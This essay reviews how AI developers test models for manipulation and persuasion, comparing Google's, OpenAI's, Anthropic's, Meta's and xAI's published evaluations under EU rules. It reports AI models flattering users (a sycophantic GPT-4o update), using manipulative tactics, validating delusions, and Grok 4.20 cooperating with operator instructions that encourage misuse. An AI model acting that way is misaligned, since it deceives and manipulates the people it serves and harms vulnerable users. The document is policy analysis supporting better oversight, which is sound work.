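Makers can also avoid sector rules by disclaiming a use. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a device for recording the brain's electrical activity, which its maker said was not for medical purposes, didn't need certification as a medical device. Similarly, under Article 25 of the AI Act, a provider that clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to give its documentation to a company that does so anyway.

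Duties on the model avoid both problems because they don't depend on a declared use. They also put the work on the company that can retrain the model. If the model frightens people by exaggerating dangers, its developer may be able to correct this for the broker, the hospital and the companion app at once. Without such a duty, each of them would have to discover the fault separately.

Supporters of sector rules can reply that when the duty is to test the model, someone must still choose the contexts. Under the Code that is largely the developer, which can't observe the broker's customers or the hospital's night shift. A good result for the bare model may also be weak evidence of how a product with its own instructions will behave, as the e-book experiment suggests. And the stricter EU duties apply only to the most advanced models, while a companion app can run on a small one.

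The two kinds of duty can complement each other. A developer could test for manipulative tactics across many domains and share the results with companies that build products, which could then measure the effect on their own users. This works only if the developer shares enough detail. It also does not cover general chatbots, where the developer makes the product itself and no sector regulator is clearly in charge.

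Laws can cover that case by attaching duties to foreseeable uses as well as declared ones. The EU's new ban on sexual images already does this by covering both systems whose makers intend them to produce such images and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Under the ban's recitals, safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, which a provider can hardly show without testing.

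Extending this approach to manipulation would be harder. An inspector can recognise a banned image by looking at it, but needs a control group to find out whether a chatbot has distorted people's decisions. No developer could test every foreseeable use, so a regulator would have to set a threshold, perhaps a minimum number of users or a minimum severity of harm. Usage records would make it difficult for developers to claim they hadn't foreseen a common use. For example, health was the most common subject when people asked Claude for personal guidance, so a developer with similar records could hardly argue that questions about medication were unforeseeable.

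## Which contexts developers say they have tested

The law mostly leaves developers to choose which contexts to test, and their published documents are the main public record of what they chose. A system card or model card describes one model and its tests. A safety framework sets out in advance which severe risks a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

Google has described its manipulation tests in more detail than OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports one manipulation test, a word game between two models, and Meta's card for Llama 4 reports none. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more on related harms, such as flattery and emotional dependence, than on manipulation itself.

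| Developer and document | What it tested | Locale | Tested on | Reason for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro framework report (November 2025) | Changes of belief, donations and petitions | UK | 610 people; simulated users for tactics | Internal experts' judgement |
| Akbulut and colleagues at Google (March 2026) | Policy, finance and health | UK, US, India | 10,101 people | High stakes; earlier work was mostly about politics in Western countries |
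| OpenAI, GPT-4o system card (August 2024) | Political opinions | US | More than 3,800 people in the voice tests | Persuasion was then a tracked risk |
| OpenAI, tests added since October 2025 | Emotional reliance and mental health | No single country | Simulated users and real conversations | Growing personal use of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic, guidance study (2026) | Sycophancy, mainly in relationship advice | No single country | Real conversations continued by new models | Relationships produced the most sycophantic conversations |
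| Meta, Llama 4 model card (April 2025) | No manipulation test | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card (April 2026) | A codeword game | None | Another model | None |

Only the Google studies and OpenAI's 2024 test measured whether a model changed people's minds, and none of them covered companionship or romance. Of the reasons in the table, only Anthropic's is based on published counts of where a harm occurs.

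### Google's critical level for manipulation

Google's framework is based on critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum set of capabilities that a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has foreseen. In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and can reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale as a result.

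The definition doesn't name the contexts. It also covers only misuse, so it fits an operator who sets out to deceive voters better than a chatbot that makes its users dependent without anyone intending it.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls the level exploratory. It recommends moderately strong protection against theft of a model that reaches it, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, which includes weapons and misalignment but not manipulation.

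Google runs early warning evaluations to find out whether a model is close to a critical level. It compares the results with an alert threshold, set low enough to be crossed before the critical level. For Gemini 3 Pro, 421 people talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read flip cards. On most measures, the model had significantly more effect than the cards. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

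Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because the report gives no figure for the threshold. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also fairly imprecise. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, a gap of less than about seven percentage points would not have been statistically significant on a measure where half the participants changed their minds.

The choice of context matters more. All the participants were in the UK, and the study measured whether they donated to a cause or signed a petition, the same two actions that Akbulut and colleagues later used for public policy. So the published evidence behind the release decision seems to come only from policy. In the larger study, the same model's measured effect on beliefs was much larger in finance than in policy. The flip cards explain part of that difference. Google may already have had the finance results in November, but a reader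 of the framework report would have seen only the policy result.

Google says it chose its domains because its internal experts considered severe harm "least remote" there, but it doesn't publish their rankings or the domains they rejected. An outside group also ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This widened the range of subjects tested, but it didn't test how the model's replies would affect what people believe.

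The report also shows that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to manipulate. Google saw no sign that this made the model more effective, and it relies mainly on efficacy to judge the critical level. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an outside study, similarly found that Gemini had got worse, while newer GPT and Claude models had improved.

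### Later Gemini models

Google doesn't repeat the full assessment for every version of a model. Its framework calls for reassessing a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. To decide, Google considers factors such as the model's size and its scores on general capability benchmarks.

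This rule suits hacking better than persuasion. Later training alone can make a model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o, so a new version could be more persuasive than the old one without scoring much higher on benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of its early warning tests, which would help if they include human participants. Its public documents don't always make this easy to follow. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach.

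Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, more than it gives to either weapons or cyberattacks. The Gemini 3 Pro report had about three pages on manipulation. About 11 of the 15 pages assess the model against the critical level, and separate sections cover threat models and independent outside testing.

The chapter on safeguards is narrower. It divides its tests of coverage and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) into cybersecurity and weapons, with no section on manipulation. Safeguards against manipulation would be harder to test this way, since a request for a persuasive message about a pension fund may be legitimate.

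### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four severe risks. To test GPT-4o's voice mode, the company surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human ones, and its conversations 65% as much. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's text as medium, by a narrow margin. Later system cards relied more on games between models, such as one in which a model posing as a con artist tries to talk another into sending money.

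In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three remaining categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its written rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

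Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni called the decision a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive.

OpenAI's criteria give the decision some support. Most harm from persuasion is gradual, and a test before release can't easily show whether a model would swing an election. But Google, which accepted much the same premise, used the slowness of the harm to justify cheaper security and kept testing. Investigations of misuse also work best against organised campaigns. They are unlikely to reveal that an ordinary user has taken bad advice about a loan, because neither the user nor OpenAI may notice.

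Keeping the old persuasion category might not have helped with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released ten days after the new framework. Its tests measured whether a model could persuade someone when told to, but the update flattered people without being told to.

OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 models released in 2025 covered only the three tracked categories. Since then, the company has returned to part of the subject by looking for emotional reliance in both its standard tests and its deployment simulations. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation even if its own framework doesn't track it.

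### What Anthropic, Meta and xAI report

Anthropic took a third approach to the same uncertainty. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. That April, it had published an experiment with 3,832 people in which arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as human ones. Anthropic chose issues on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration, because opinions on them would be easier to change. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it probably overestimates the effect on issues that people care about.

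Anthropic's more recent system cards rely heavily on automated audits. One model plays the user and simulates the setting, and another scores the tested model for traits such as deceiving the user, sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These audits cover many invented situations with little effort, but the researchers' starting scenarios determine which situations are covered, and no real person's beliefs are affected because the user is simulated.

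Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The Llama 4 model card adds child safety. Since anyone can download Llama 4 and build a companion app on it, Meta is less able than the others to discover manipulation after release.

xAI does list harmful manipulation as a risk, with large-scale disinformation as the main concern. Its test is a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI created. The tested model has to get another model to say a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself and without the other model guessing it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older, smaller Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model that does poorly at such a simple game poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

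That inference is weak because slipping a codeword into a conversation is a different skill from changing someone's mind. Even the older Grok-3 changed people's minds in the British political experiments.

In an automated audit reported in the same card, Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions in 2% of cases, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. But when the deploying company's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model's better instruction following. The increase suggests that the product is worth testing separately, since the model could behave much worse in a broker's app with hidden instructions than in a plain chat window.

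xAI's refusal test uses harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. The card gives only one overall rate, so readers can't tell whether the model does worse in, say, Arabic than in English.

### High-risk uses in usage policies

Developers also publish rules for their customers, and these contain lists of risky contexts that are often longer than the lists of tests:

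- OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine, migration and law enforcement.
- Anthropic's policy has special requirements for consumer-facing uses in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing, academic admissions and journalism. A qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the consumer, and the company must disclose that it used AI.
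- Google restricts automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing, unless a human supervises them.
- xAI states that Grok 4.20 is not intended for autonomous decisions in medicine, law, finance or safety-critical systems without human oversight and validation by an expert in the field.

These rules pass much of the work to the company that builds the product. That makes some sense, because a hospital, unlike a model developer, can see its patients. But Kalkar and colleagues found that these companies seldom get the information they need to test properly. A requirement for human review also doesn't show whether the review works. For example, a tired recruiter may approve whatever the model ranks first.

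The rules fit the developer's own chatbot badly because when someone asks ChatGPT about a pension, the only person involved is the one asking. The lists also leave out companionship and relationship advice, which no profession exists to review.

A context can appear on one of these lists without the developer having tested for manipulation there. For example, OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria written by 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. It is unusually broad, but it measures whether the answers are good, so a model could score well and still be able to frighten a patient into buying a supplement when told to.

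### What reviews of coverage have counted

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022), was the best-known early attempt to close gaps in testing. The researchers described each test scenario by task, domain and language, then chose a subset of the possible combinations, giving priority to tasks that serve users directly. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on 17.9% of the benchmark's 16 core scenarios. The researchers raised this to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. They also listed what they had left out, including most languages other than English. Few system cards include such a list, although it would let readers distinguish deliberate omissions from oversights.

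HELM mostly scored text. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by Weidinger and colleagues, argued that testers should also study people using the system and its effects on society. It found that many kinds of harm had few tests or none, and that most existing tests examined only the model.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. More than a quarter of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever tasks are easy to get, such as existing exam questions. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Manipulation tests could have the same fault if researchers choose political claims because debating sites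 supply thousands of them. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so even differences within the chosen tasks are often uncertain.

Safety frameworks do poorly on the same point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable by the industry's own standards.

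The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories fixed in advance. This is a serious weakness for context-dependent harms, because a company that checks only its listed risks has no routine way to discover new uses, such as people asking its model to settle their divorces. Audits of real conversations can fill part of this gap, but outsiders can't be sure the audits will continue if the framework doesn't mention them.

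The balance within individual cards is similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted pages in the release documents available that July. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had 16 pages on frontier risks and seven on other safety tests. Page counts are a crude measure, since one good experiment can take less space than ten weak ones, but they indicate where a company expects readers to look.

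### Tests that nobody has published

Developers may have run tests that these documents don't report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared by 9 April.

Developers have some good reasons to hold back results. A list of the tactics that work best on lonely users, for example, would help people exploit them. Other results may exist only in reports to regulators, because signatories of the Code of Practice send their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office and the public may see only a summary. Companies can also withhold a result because it is embarrassing, and readers can't tell the reason from the published record.

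Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published commitments, and they warn that these may not match what the companies do. A company could promise careful testing and skip it, or test carefully without having promised to.

This makes comparisons between developers unfair to the most open one. Critics can question Google's use of British participants and its flip cards because Google described them. They have much less to say about a company that reports nothing, even if its testing is worse. For a fairer comparison, every developer would need to publish at least the contexts it considered, the ones it tested and its reasons for leaving out the rest. That would reveal few dangerous details and let outside evaluators spend their limited budgets on contexts that nobody has tested.
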